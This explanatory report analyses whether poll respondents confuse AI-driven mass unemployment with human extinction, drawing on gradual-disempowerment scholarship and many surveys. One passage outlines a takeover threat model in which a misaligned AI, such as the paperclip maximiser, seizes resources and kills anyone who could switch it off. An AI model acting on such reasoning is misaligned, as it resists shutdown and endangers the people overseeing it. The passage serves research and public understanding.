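In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Oxford researcher Adam Bales describes how unemployment could contribute to a catastrophe by weakening the state. He draws on historical accounts in which inequality leaves many ambitious people shut out of the elite. They try to overthrow it with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state. A weakened state copes less well with cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The rich may be slow to help because private hospitals and gated communities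 protect them from much of the harm.

Up to this point, Bales's account resembles the unemployment chain, but he then explains how the damage could become permanent. A small group might seize power and hold it with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Or competition might push companies and governments to hand over so many decisions that nobody could take them back. In both cases, the lasting danger is a new order that people can't change, which may emerge from a period of disorder.

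Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve further study. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves out most of the ways AI might strengthen governments or one harm might reduce another, so his model does not estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a much shorter route. Its flowchart for the gradual loss of control runs from widespread use of AI to displaced workers, and then to people who can't afford to survive. A poll respondent could easily have the same sequence in mind. But the last step happens only if nobody supports the people who lose their jobs, and the accompanying text describes meeting their needs as one of the main ways to manage the risk.

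### How this differs from the unemployment chain and from takeover

In the unemployment scenario, job losses lead to catastrophe through poverty and unrest, but gradual disempowerment requires neither. Everyone could receive a generous income and live peacefully while having no say in how the AI economy develops.

Gradual disempowerment also requires far more displacement. In 1933, three-quarters of American workers still had jobs, and the government depended on them. A government would also depend on the workers in Amodei's imagined country with 20% unemployment. People would lose their leverage only if AI could replace nearly all of them, including soldiers and officials. Even then, the official unemployment rate could be low, because a government might give everyone a job that produced nothing anybody needed. These jobs would provide an income and perhaps some self-respect, but people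 couldn't win concessions by refusing to do them.

Riots bring society closer to collapse in the unemployment chain, but in gradual disempowerment they may show that people can still make their rulers listen. The Swing riots, for example, probably slowed the spread of threshing machines and contributed to political reform. A population that was resigned and mostly quiet, like the villagers of Marienthal, might be easier to disempower permanently.

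In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving out this kind of resistance. Their scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has already done, so major conflict could begin while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers.

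This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. Disempowerment could still happen, because the resistance could fail or the winners could use the conflict to tighten their control. But the outcome is harder to predict than it would be if influence eroded steadily.

In the takeover argument, AI systems act against humans. Unemployment plays no part, so this could happen even in a country with full employment. Suppose developers give an extremely capable AI a goal that doesn't quite match what they want. The standard illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It could make more paperclips if it had more resources, and it couldn't make any if someone switched it off, so it might seize control and kill anyone who could stop it, even if it hated nobody.

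In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people gradually hand control to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. They don't assume that any AI seeks power or betrays its owners. Displacement could also make an AI takeover easier without causing it. Bales notes that a takeover normally requires an AI that is both extremely capable and extremely keen on power, but that a weaker one might succeed in a society that already let AI make most of its important decisions.

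### Would votes, property and welfare protect people?

The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, and politicians court retired people even though they don't work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, makes this objection, noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that governments could redistribute money to people who lose their jobs to AI.

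Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a vote matters only if someone carries out the result. Today that depends on large numbers of officials, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to help a leader who has lost an election, whereas machines might not refuse. Retired people, too, live in countries that depend on workers, most of whom hope to draw a pension one day. These replies show that democracy has relied partly on human labour, but they don't show that elections would stop working without it, especially if the law required AI systems to obey the courts.

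Property might also protect people. Many retirees live on savings and investments, and everyone could in principle do the same by owning shares in AI companies. In a 2026 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted that this protection would last. He imagined a small group of humans who formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but who neither produce anything nor make the decisions. He observed that kings once held absolute power but became figureheads, and that the human owners might too.

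Duvenaud also said that the outcome was far from certain, partly because keeping humans alive would be very cheap for such an economy. His example of the British monarchy supports that caution, since it lost nearly all its power but kept its palaces, a case of relative but not absolute disempowerment. People who own nothing when they lose their jobs to AI would be in a worse position, because they would have no assets for property rights to protect.

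*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes a pattern in how people respond to the argument that automation could strip people of economic power. They first answer that the state will redistribute the money. When told that the state may lose interest in people it doesn't need, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. Each answer relies on an institution that the argument has already called into question.

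That is a fair warning against assuming that some other institution will always step in. But not all institutions fail under pressure, and a safeguard set up early could strengthen the others. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends passing taxes on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. A later government could repeal such a tax, but it would have to take money away from people used to receiving it, and past spending cuts suggest this would anger them.

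*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different doubt. It says that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on AI being misaligned, or pursuing goals people didn't intend, or leave a few humans in power. For example, if a company's AI faithfully serves its shareholders, they remain rich and can still give orders, so humanity as a whole hasn't lost control even though most people have.

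That might be little comfort to everyone outside the ruling group. Bales counts extreme concentration of power among humans as a possible existential catastrophe if it lasts. But human rulers quarrel, die and sometimes change their minds, so it is harder to be confident their rule would be permanent.

### Is losing influence as bad as extinction?

Loss of influence is different from extinction, and some people wouldn't consider it a catastrophe. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their share of wealth and decision-making but keep legal rights and live alongside AI without violence. By the researchers' definition, permanently losing control over humanity's future could be an existential catastrophe even if people lived comfortably. Whether a particular loss is drastic enough to count depends on how much someone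 values that control and how good people's lives are without it.

Disempowerment could also lead to extinction. If nobody with power cared what people needed, AI-run industry might take over farmland or pollute the air and water. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates about a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. This is one person's judgement, far higher than the 6% that the median expert in the forecasting tournament gave for human extinction from any cause by 2100. A population reduced to poverty could survive for a very long time, so those who argue that disempowerment would lead to extinction have to explain why even small, self-sufficient communities would die out.

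A respondent who says that AI could end the human race because it will cause another Great Depression has therefore made a mistake. If people lost all power for good, that would be an existential catastrophe, but still not extinction. To answer the question about the human race, the reasoning needs to include some way for everyone to die.

| Outcome | Is it existential? | Could economic displacement lead to it? |
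|---|---|---|
| Recession | No. The economy recovers, usually within a few years. | Yes. Fairly modest job losses could be enough if they came quickly. |
| Economic collapse followed by recovery | No. The suffering could be immense, but humanity keeps its long-term prospects. | Possibly, if job losses were very large and governments failed to replace people's incomes. |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, if the loss of control is drastic and people have no realistic way to reverse it. | Possibly, but AI would have to replace nearly all human work, including in government and the armed forces, and the political safeguards would have to fail. |
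| Extinction | Yes. | Not by itself. Something else would have to kill the survivors, such as an AI economy that destroyed what they needed to live. |

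## Do people confuse economic collapse with extinction?

Some people who tell a pollster that AI could end humanity may be confusing extinction with another Great Depression. But someone who worries about both jobs and human survival isn't necessarily confusing the two.

### Five explanations for having both fears

The two fears may be separate beliefs. Someone can expect companies to replace their staff with AI, and also expect a very capable AI to escape control, without connecting the two. In the August 2025 survey for Reuters, 71% were concerned about permanent job loss and 58% saw a risk to humankind's future. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 41% of respondents (0.71 × 0.58) would hold both.

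Other people may think that unemployment could lead to extinction, perhaps through unrest and war. Their reasoning may be weak, but they know that the two are different.

People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked, which psychologists call attribute substitution. It is hard to judge whether AI could end humanity, and most people have had little reason to form a view. They can much more easily notice how uneasy AI makes them feel, or imagine losing a job, and they may report that feeling without realising they have answered a different question.

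Or they may dislike AI in general. A person who finds the technology creepy, or resents the companies that sell it, may agree with almost any criticism of it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that one worry usually doesn't crowd out another. General dislike of AI would be one reason for worries to go together.

The question's wording may also cover both economic collapse and extinction. A collapse that left people without food would threaten the survival of many humans, so a respondent who has that in mind can honestly say that AI could "threaten human survival". That respondent has understood the question, and the pollster should have worded it more narrowly.

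Only loose wording and substitution would lead people to mix economic collapse with extinction, and substitution (answering an easier question than the one asked) would do so only if the easier question was about the economy. Someone who answers "Does AI scare me?" instead of "Could AI end humanity?" has given an unreliable answer, but not one about unemployment.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
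|---|---|---|
| Separate beliefs | People who fear for jobs are no more likely than others to fear extinction. | Ask the same people both questions and count how many have both fears. |
| Job loss as a cause | Good news about jobs makes people less afraid of catastrophe. | Show a random half of the sample good news about jobs, then ask everyone about catastrophe. |
| An easier question | More people express concern about extinction just after answering questions about jobs. | Reverse the order of the questions for a random half. |
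| General dislike | Worry about jobs goes with worry about extinction no more closely than with any other worry about AI. | Check whether the link disappears among people with similar overall attitudes to AI. |
| Loose wording | Fewer people express concern when the question rules out an economic reading. | Give each half of the sample a different wording. |

No single test would settle the matter. Asking about jobs first, for example, might simply remind people that unemployment could cause a catastrophe. Asking people to explain their answers would help test all five explanations, but those who answered an easier question than the one asked may not realize it and might make up a reason afterwards.

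### Headlines about the end of humanity

The largest experiments on the subject were designed for another purpose, to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, as critics of those warnings often say. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the three experiments online between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

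One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks and immediate harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these were and how much impact they would have.

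The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant at the 5% level after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential risks (1 to 10) | | | +0.31* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
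| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | | | +0.14* |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made existential risks seem more credible, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and didn't consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. The one sizeable fall in worry, in May, narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level and didn't recur in June. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts this as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from immediate harms, but notes that it could still influence funding and regulators' attention.

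Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi also used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found that questions about existential and immediate risks fell into different groups. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the study shows that people can tell theoretical dangers from tangible problems and take both seriously.

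That is good evidence against the crudest form of confusion, in which people have a single fear of AI. But in February the existential headlines also raised ratings for immediate harms, by nearly two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential ones. We would expect this if bad news of any kind makes people more negative about AI as a whole. The effect on ratings for immediate harms was smaller in June and could have been chance.

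Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask participants what they picture when they think of a catastrophe, so the experiments don't show this. They counted job losses among the immediate harms, alongside bias and misinformation. Economic collapse fits neither the immediate nor the existential category well, since it would be far worse than the job losses people can already see and far less final than extinction. A participant could easily distinguish biased hiring software from the end of the world and still think of mass unemployment as the end of the world. The people who read the existential headlines had also just learned what sort of danger the researchers meant, while respondents in an ordinary poll have to work that out for themselves.

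The same data could provide a more relevant test, because some participants read about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. If those headlines made existential risks seem more credible, people might be treating present harms as a step towards catastrophe, or they might be reacting from a general dislike of AI. The article gives no effect size for this comparison, but Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so others could calculate one. A new experiment with headlines solely about unemployment would be better still.

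### Why some people reject the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

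Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a second survey, in which 1,101 Americans explained their answers in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and each could count under several. The most common theme was that other priorities mattered more (36%), followed by the views that AI wouldn't cause extinction (23.4%) and that it wasn't a threat yet (21.6%). Smaller groups thought people would keep AI under control (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%), or thought it couldn't cause harm (5%).

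Jobs don't appear among the priorities in the published comments. Respondents named nuclear war, pandemics and especially climate change, and a few mentioned famine, air quality or social movements. The statement had mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which partly explains why so many people wrote about them, but respondents brought up climate change unprompted. Rethink Priorities published only a selection of comments and no count for each priority, so a few people may have named unemployment.

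Some of the roughly 80 people who denied that AI would cause extinction still thought it dangerous. One wanted careful monitoring to prevent bad effects, and another was more afraid of governments using the technology on their own people. These respondents clearly distinguished extinction from lesser harms. Anyone who saw job loss as AI's real danger had a good opportunity to say so here, but none of the published comments says this.

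But someone who took "extinction" to include economic ruin would be more likely to agree with the statement, so people who rejected it are the wrong group to check for this confusion. Rethink Priorities didn't sort the comments from people who agreed because it found them less informative, as many simply repeated that AI was risky. Those people may have asked themselves whether AI was dangerous rather than whether it could kill everyone, or they may not have felt like writing much.

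David Moss, who wrote the report, suggests that comparing AI with nuclear war might stop people from mistaking a claim about extinction for one about lesser problems, "such as job loss". That is a reasonable guess about how people might misread the statement, but the survey didn't test it.

### Rating extinction and job loss separately

If people thought of extinction and mass job loss as the same danger, they should rate the two similarly. A German survey allows a direct comparison. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 members of the public each rate a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI would do within ten years. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared their answers with those of 119 academic AI experts.

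Participants rated how likely each development was, how much of a risk it posed to them personally, and how positive or negative it would be. The researchers converted the six-point scales to a range of −100 to +100.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood (public) | Personal risk (public) | Value if true (public) | Value if true (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −43 | −81 |
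| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 | −34 | +3 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | +15 | −28 | −9 |
| divides society | +42 | +47 | −40 | −78 |
| makes society lazy | +27 | +38 | −36 | −27 |
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −66 | −92 |

The public thought AI would probably destroy many jobs but probably not humanity. The gap of about 65 points equals more than one and a half steps on the original scale and is far too large to be chance. Most people can't have treated the two statements as the same.

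The averages don't rule out that a sizeable minority of respondents could still have treated the two statements as equivalent. Suppose these respondents rated both at +46 for likelihood, while everyone else matched the experts, who rated the destruction of humanity at −76. They would have to make up about 46% of the public to produce its average of −20. That estimate is much too high, because it assumes that the public has no other reason to be more pessimistic than experts.

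When rating how bad each outcome would be, the public gave the destruction of humanity −43, only ten points worse than the destruction of many jobs, and that difference may be due to chance. They rated criminal misuse worse than either. Some people may have taken "destroys humanity" to mean something closer to a ruined society than the death of everyone.

The experts' answers make that interpretation less convincing. They also rated criminal misuse as worse than the destruction of humanity, and they presumably understood both terms. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their averages are rough, but people evidently don't use such scales very literally. Some may have rated an outcome less harshly because they couldn't take it seriously, despite being told to assume it had come true. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of brief scenarios capture people's feelings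 more than their careful judgements.

The experts rated extinction and job loss 84 points apart, a far larger gap than the public's. They saw the loss of many jobs as roughly neutral, perhaps because they expected benefits from automation. The public's ratings were closer together across most of the 71 statements, so the small gap between extinction and job loss isn't evidence that people connect those two in particular.

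Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study similarly expected existential risks to have about as much impact as immediate harms. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer distinction among American voters. In October 2023, 396 registered voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Like the 118 AI experts who completed the same survey, they considered existential outcomes much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but also much more damaging.

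That survey described most of its risks in detail and gave an impact scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic", which may have led people to think harder about severity. If so, some of the apparent overlap in other surveys comes from how researchers ask their questions, and better questions would reduce it.

### Do the two worries go together?

To tell whether the people who worry about jobs are the same ones who worry about extinction, researchers need the correlation between individuals' answers, which averages don't show. None of these studies publishes the correlation between an extinction question and a question about mass unemployment. The German survey would be a poor source for it, because only about 46 of the 1,100 participants would have rated both "destroys humanity" and "destroys many jobs".

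Several studies combine worries about AI into one score, and their published statistics make it possible to work out how closely the answers go together on average. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a scale's consistency. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults about eight possible outcomes of AI. These included a threat to a job the respondent had trained for and enjoyed, robots becoming conscious, faked election material, robot carers for the elderly, and kitten-shaped robots that teach young children to read. Cronbach's alpha for the eight items was 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between the answers to any two of them.

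A general dislike of AI is the obvious explanation for a link between such different worries, since hardly anyone would think that reading robots cause job losses or conscious machines. People who had used AI tools more often also had less concern overall, as did people who trusted science more. Similarly, Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms on its list.

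But answers with a correlation of 0.46 can still reflect largely separate beliefs, since they share only about 21% of their variation (0.46 squared). If the two answers in the survey for Reuters had a correlation of that size, about 51% of people would have both worries, compared with 41% if the worries were unrelated. Anthropic's figures also limit how much general dislike of AI can explain. Since 64% worried about job loss and 27% about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, more than half of those who worried about job loss can't have worried about the rogue AI.

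Psychologists in several countries use another questionnaire that covers both dangers, the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale. Respondents rate how far they agree that they are afraid of AI, that it will destroy humankind, and that many people will lose their jobs because of it. Cronbach's alpha for these three fear statements was 0.77 in *The darker side of positive AI attitudes*, a study of social media use, and 0.66 in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*. Those figures imply average correlations between the statements of about 0.53 and 0.39. The correlation between the extinction and job statements alone could be weaker or stronger, because the averages also include the statement about general fear.

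The combined fear score merges answers about extinction and job loss, even when respondents distinguish between the two. Someone who strongly agrees that AI will cause job losses, strongly disagrees that it will destroy humankind, and is neutral about fearing AI gets the same score as someone who is neutral on all three. If a study reports only the total, readers can't tell these respondents apart.

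Worries can also be correlated and still be distinct. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of university music students, used a 21-question scale with an alpha of 0.952, which implies an average correlation of about 0.49 between questions. But factor analysis supported four separate kinds of anxiety, with job replacement distinct from wider social and technological risks. So a general dislike of AI could affect both kinds of worry even though Hoes and Gilardi found separate factors.

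The most suggestive evidence that people see a causal connection comes from the American voters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for groups of risks whose ratings correlated above 0.5. Voters who thought a global financial meltdown was likely also tended to think catastrophic outcomes were likely, but the experts' ratings didn't show this link. The researchers concluded that voters commonly connect misuse with political and economic risks, and those risks with catastrophe.

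General dislike alone should raise all the correlations by similar amounts, so a particular link between finance and catastrophe suggests that some voters connected the two. That connection may not involve unemployment, because the question about financial meltdown gave the example of automated trading causing a stock market crash. A separate question covered job losses and obsolete skills, and the researchers don't report that its likelihood ratings clustered with those for catastrophe. The 0.5 cut-off also exaggerates small differences, such as that between correlations of 0.49 and 0.51.

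Some of the survey's questions about existential risk mentioned economic hardship. The question about dystopia described an AI taking over the world's governments and gave extreme poverty as one possible result. The question about the collapse of civilisation described people losing control of an automated food supply, followed by mass famine. Only the extinction question gave no example. Combining the three answers into one measure of existential worry would therefore include some fear of poverty and hunger.

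### How much blending has anyone measured?

None of these studies measured how much people blend economic collapse with extinction, because none included follow-up questions about what respondents meant or a split-sample experiment on the wording of an extinction question. Any estimate is therefore an inference from surveys that had other purposes.

Much of the overlap between fear of job losses and fear of human extinction probably comes from people holding two separate beliefs. People give very different odds for the two outcomes, and many worry about only one. The two worries still occur together more often than chance would predict, and the best-supported explanation is a general dislike of AI. This dislike explains why some people worry more than others about every AI risk, but not why the public considers one outcome so much more likely than the other.

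Some people also see job loss as a cause of catastrophe. About a fifth of the British public expected AI job losses to cause civil unrest. The evidence that people see job loss as a cause of extinction is weaker, because the financial link among American voters is only a hint of this.

Substitution and loose wording both remain possible, mainly because nobody has tested them properly. If people do answer an easier question, there is little reason to assume that the easier question is usually about jobs. Unemployment is only one of several common worries people give when they describe their concerns about AI in their own words, so many would probably fall back on a general sense that AI is dangerous. Loose wording seems more likely to produce specifically economic answers, because it lets people who have thought about mass unemployment say so.

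An ordinary poll could test whether people confuse economic collapse with extinction. Suppose 1,000 people were asked about AI threatening human survival, and another 1,000 about AI killing every human being. If half of the first group expressed concern, and one in ten of those had only economic collapse in mind, the share expressing concern would be five points lower in the second group. With samples of this size, that difference would be just large enough to detect. A follow-up question would still be needed to show that those people had been thinking of the economy and not, for example, a war that left some survivors.

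## What do polls about AI and human survival measure?

Three American polls in September 2026 covered the worst that AI might do, and each described it differently. The research firm Public First ran the earliest for the news site Politico. It surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so presumably weren't sure.

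CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed on 18 September and reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This wording steers people away from thinking about unemployment, because a model acting on its own doesn't sound like an employer cutting staff. But "harm" can also include harm that isn't fatal.

A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The heavily hedged phrase "could potentially" makes it easy to express concern. Nearly half of the concerned group, 35% of all adults, were only somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

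In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. So at least 20% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not say they expected more harm than good. A general dislike of AI does not explain their answers well.

The Quinnipiac University Poll comparison described earlier also didn't include the economy. In it, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI for harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Some of the 52% may still have had jobs in mind, since many people would say that a boss who replaces his staff with software is using AI to harm them.

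These polls followed some alarming news. Landymore mentions an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and an essay in which Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Quinnipiac's release refers to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Respondents were probably thinking more about dangerous machines, and somewhat less about unemployment, than they would have been in a quieter month.

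### Which wordings let economic collapse in

YouGov's question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" is the hardest to interpret as a question about economic harm. "Human survival" also excludes economic collapse if people take it literally, but hurried respondents may not distinguish everyone's survival from many people's. "Destroy humanity" has a similar weakness, because "destroy" can mean "ruin."

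In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, found that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a "catastrophic event", a term loose enough to cover either a stock market crash or a nuclear launch. The institute also found that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Agreement with this much more extreme claim was only ten points lower, perhaps because "could" and "eventually" make it easy to accept.

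An older survey gives a rough idea of how many people would call an economic slump catastrophic. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* reproduces the questions Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults for a study they published in 2019. Each person rated five global risks, chosen at random from a list of 15. One risk on the list was a global recession, described as economic decline in several major countries, leading to lower incomes and high unemployment. Of those who rated it, 15% said the impact would be catastrophic, the highest point on the scale, and another 35% said severe. Of those who rated weapons of mass destruction, 38% said the impact would be catastrophic.

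About one American in seven put a recession in the top category, even though "severe" was just below it. More would presumably put years of mass unemployment there. This is good evidence that a poll about AI "catastrophe" measures some economic fears, though it doesn't show how many people think of the economy when nobody mentions it.

Zhang and Dafoe's item on AI explicitly included economic damage, describing AI causing "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". The introduction to the list set the threshold at a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. A tenth of the world losing income would meet that threshold even if nobody died. Of those who rated the item, 28% gave it at least a 60% chance of happening within ten years. The share who said the impact would be catastrophic was 15%, the same as for the recession.

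In a later question in the same survey, 51% put the chance of technological unemployment around the world at 60% or more, nearly twice the share who put the chance of widespread harm from AI that high. Many people evidently expected machines to take jobs without expecting the result to be a global disaster, even though the definition of widespread harm included the economy.

| Poll | Danger described | Result | Would economic collapse alone fit? |
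|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2026 | AI causes the end of the human race on Earth | 45% concerned | No |
| Politico, September 2026 | Advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk | Not literally, but "destroy" can mean ruin |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI threatens human survival | 73% concerned | Not literally, but poverty threatens many people's survival |
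| CBS News, September 2026 | AI models act on their own to harm people | Most people worried | Possibly, if the models cause it and harm includes lost income |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI accidentally causes a catastrophic event | 86% say it could happen | Yes |
| GovAI, 2019 | AI causes widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment | 28% give it at least a 60% chance | Yes, the definition includes economic harm |

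### One month, and answers from 4% to 46%

Several surveys from April 2023 show how much a question's format can affect the answers, even when the question is clearly about extinction. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat).

Critics on social media and in the press objected to the questions that came first. One was about a pause in AI development and quoted an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened people just before they answered. So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens from 7 to 11 April and moved the pause question to the end. YouGov first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes. It also let people say that AI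 couldn't possibly end the human race. The 10% who said so skipped the question about concern.

The result was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This suggests that the order of the questions made little difference, but it doesn't prove it, because YouGov made several changes at once and some could have raised concern while others lowered it.

The second poll also showed how easily people express concern. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, since naming a cause seems to make the danger more worrying. A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Some of the concern about AI in polls like these is probably just as shallow.

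Later that month Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and argued that "concerned" was ambiguous, because it could refer to how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. So it asked about likelihood and worry separately, and set time limits. It found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50. When people had to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

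| Question, April 2023 | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, no time limit (YouGov) | 44% |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
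| AI the most likely cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

Someone who thinks AI might end humanity in 200 years, but that nuclear war is more likely to do so first, would count only in the first two rows. The time limit probably explains much of the drop from 44% to 22%. The answer options may also contribute, since Rethink Priorities let people choose "only slightly likely", which put cautious people below its cut-off.

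People might also hide a belief that they think sounds unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that a few people hid the belief or that people are bad at guessing what others think, and Rethink Priorities had no way to tell.

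In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of respondents worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely linked to worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggests that job loss may be easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who believe in both. If so, respondents who judge how concerned they are about AI by recalling recent worries could be thinking of work.

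### Where the series stand

YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race, so its polls are the best guide to how answers have changed. Its figure was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in late 2024 from a survey with the same wording. In spring 2026 YouGov's figure was 45%, almost the same as three years earlier, despite rapid progress in AI.

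YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are now concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If moderates fall in between, the overall share is now probably about half. A change in how people understand "the end of the human race" is unlikely to explain why concern rose 19 points among liberals but not among conservatives. Liberals may have become more afraid of extinction or more hostile to AI and its makers, and the poll question can't distinguish between the two.

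The Politico poll has a similar but smaller gap. The Express Tribune reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. But Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain", so the difference comes from people with less extreme views.

AI ranks much lower when people choose causes of extinction from a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American citizens that August, 16% put AI among the three most likely causes, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and pandemics (26%). That is less than half of the 34% who named AI without a list in the Existential Risk Observatory's latest survey, though the news and the sampling had also changed between the two surveys.

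In the same August survey, 62% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. At least 46% of respondents therefore expected a net loss of jobs but didn't put AI among their top three causes of extinction. Some may have ranked it fourth, but people who saw job losses as a step toward extinction would have had a good reason to choose AI, and most of those who expected losses evidently didn't.

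YouGov (2023) has a longer series for Britain, in which the share choosing AI from a similar list rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023. Ten of the twelve points of that rise came after February 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

### Correcting for economic answers

Suppose a share *C* of adults say they are concerned about human survival, and a share *b* of those people mean only economic collapse. Among everyone else, a share *m* fear extinction but haven't said they are concerned, perhaps because they took "concerned" to mean losing sleep over it. The share who really fear extinction is then

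*C*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *C*)*m*.

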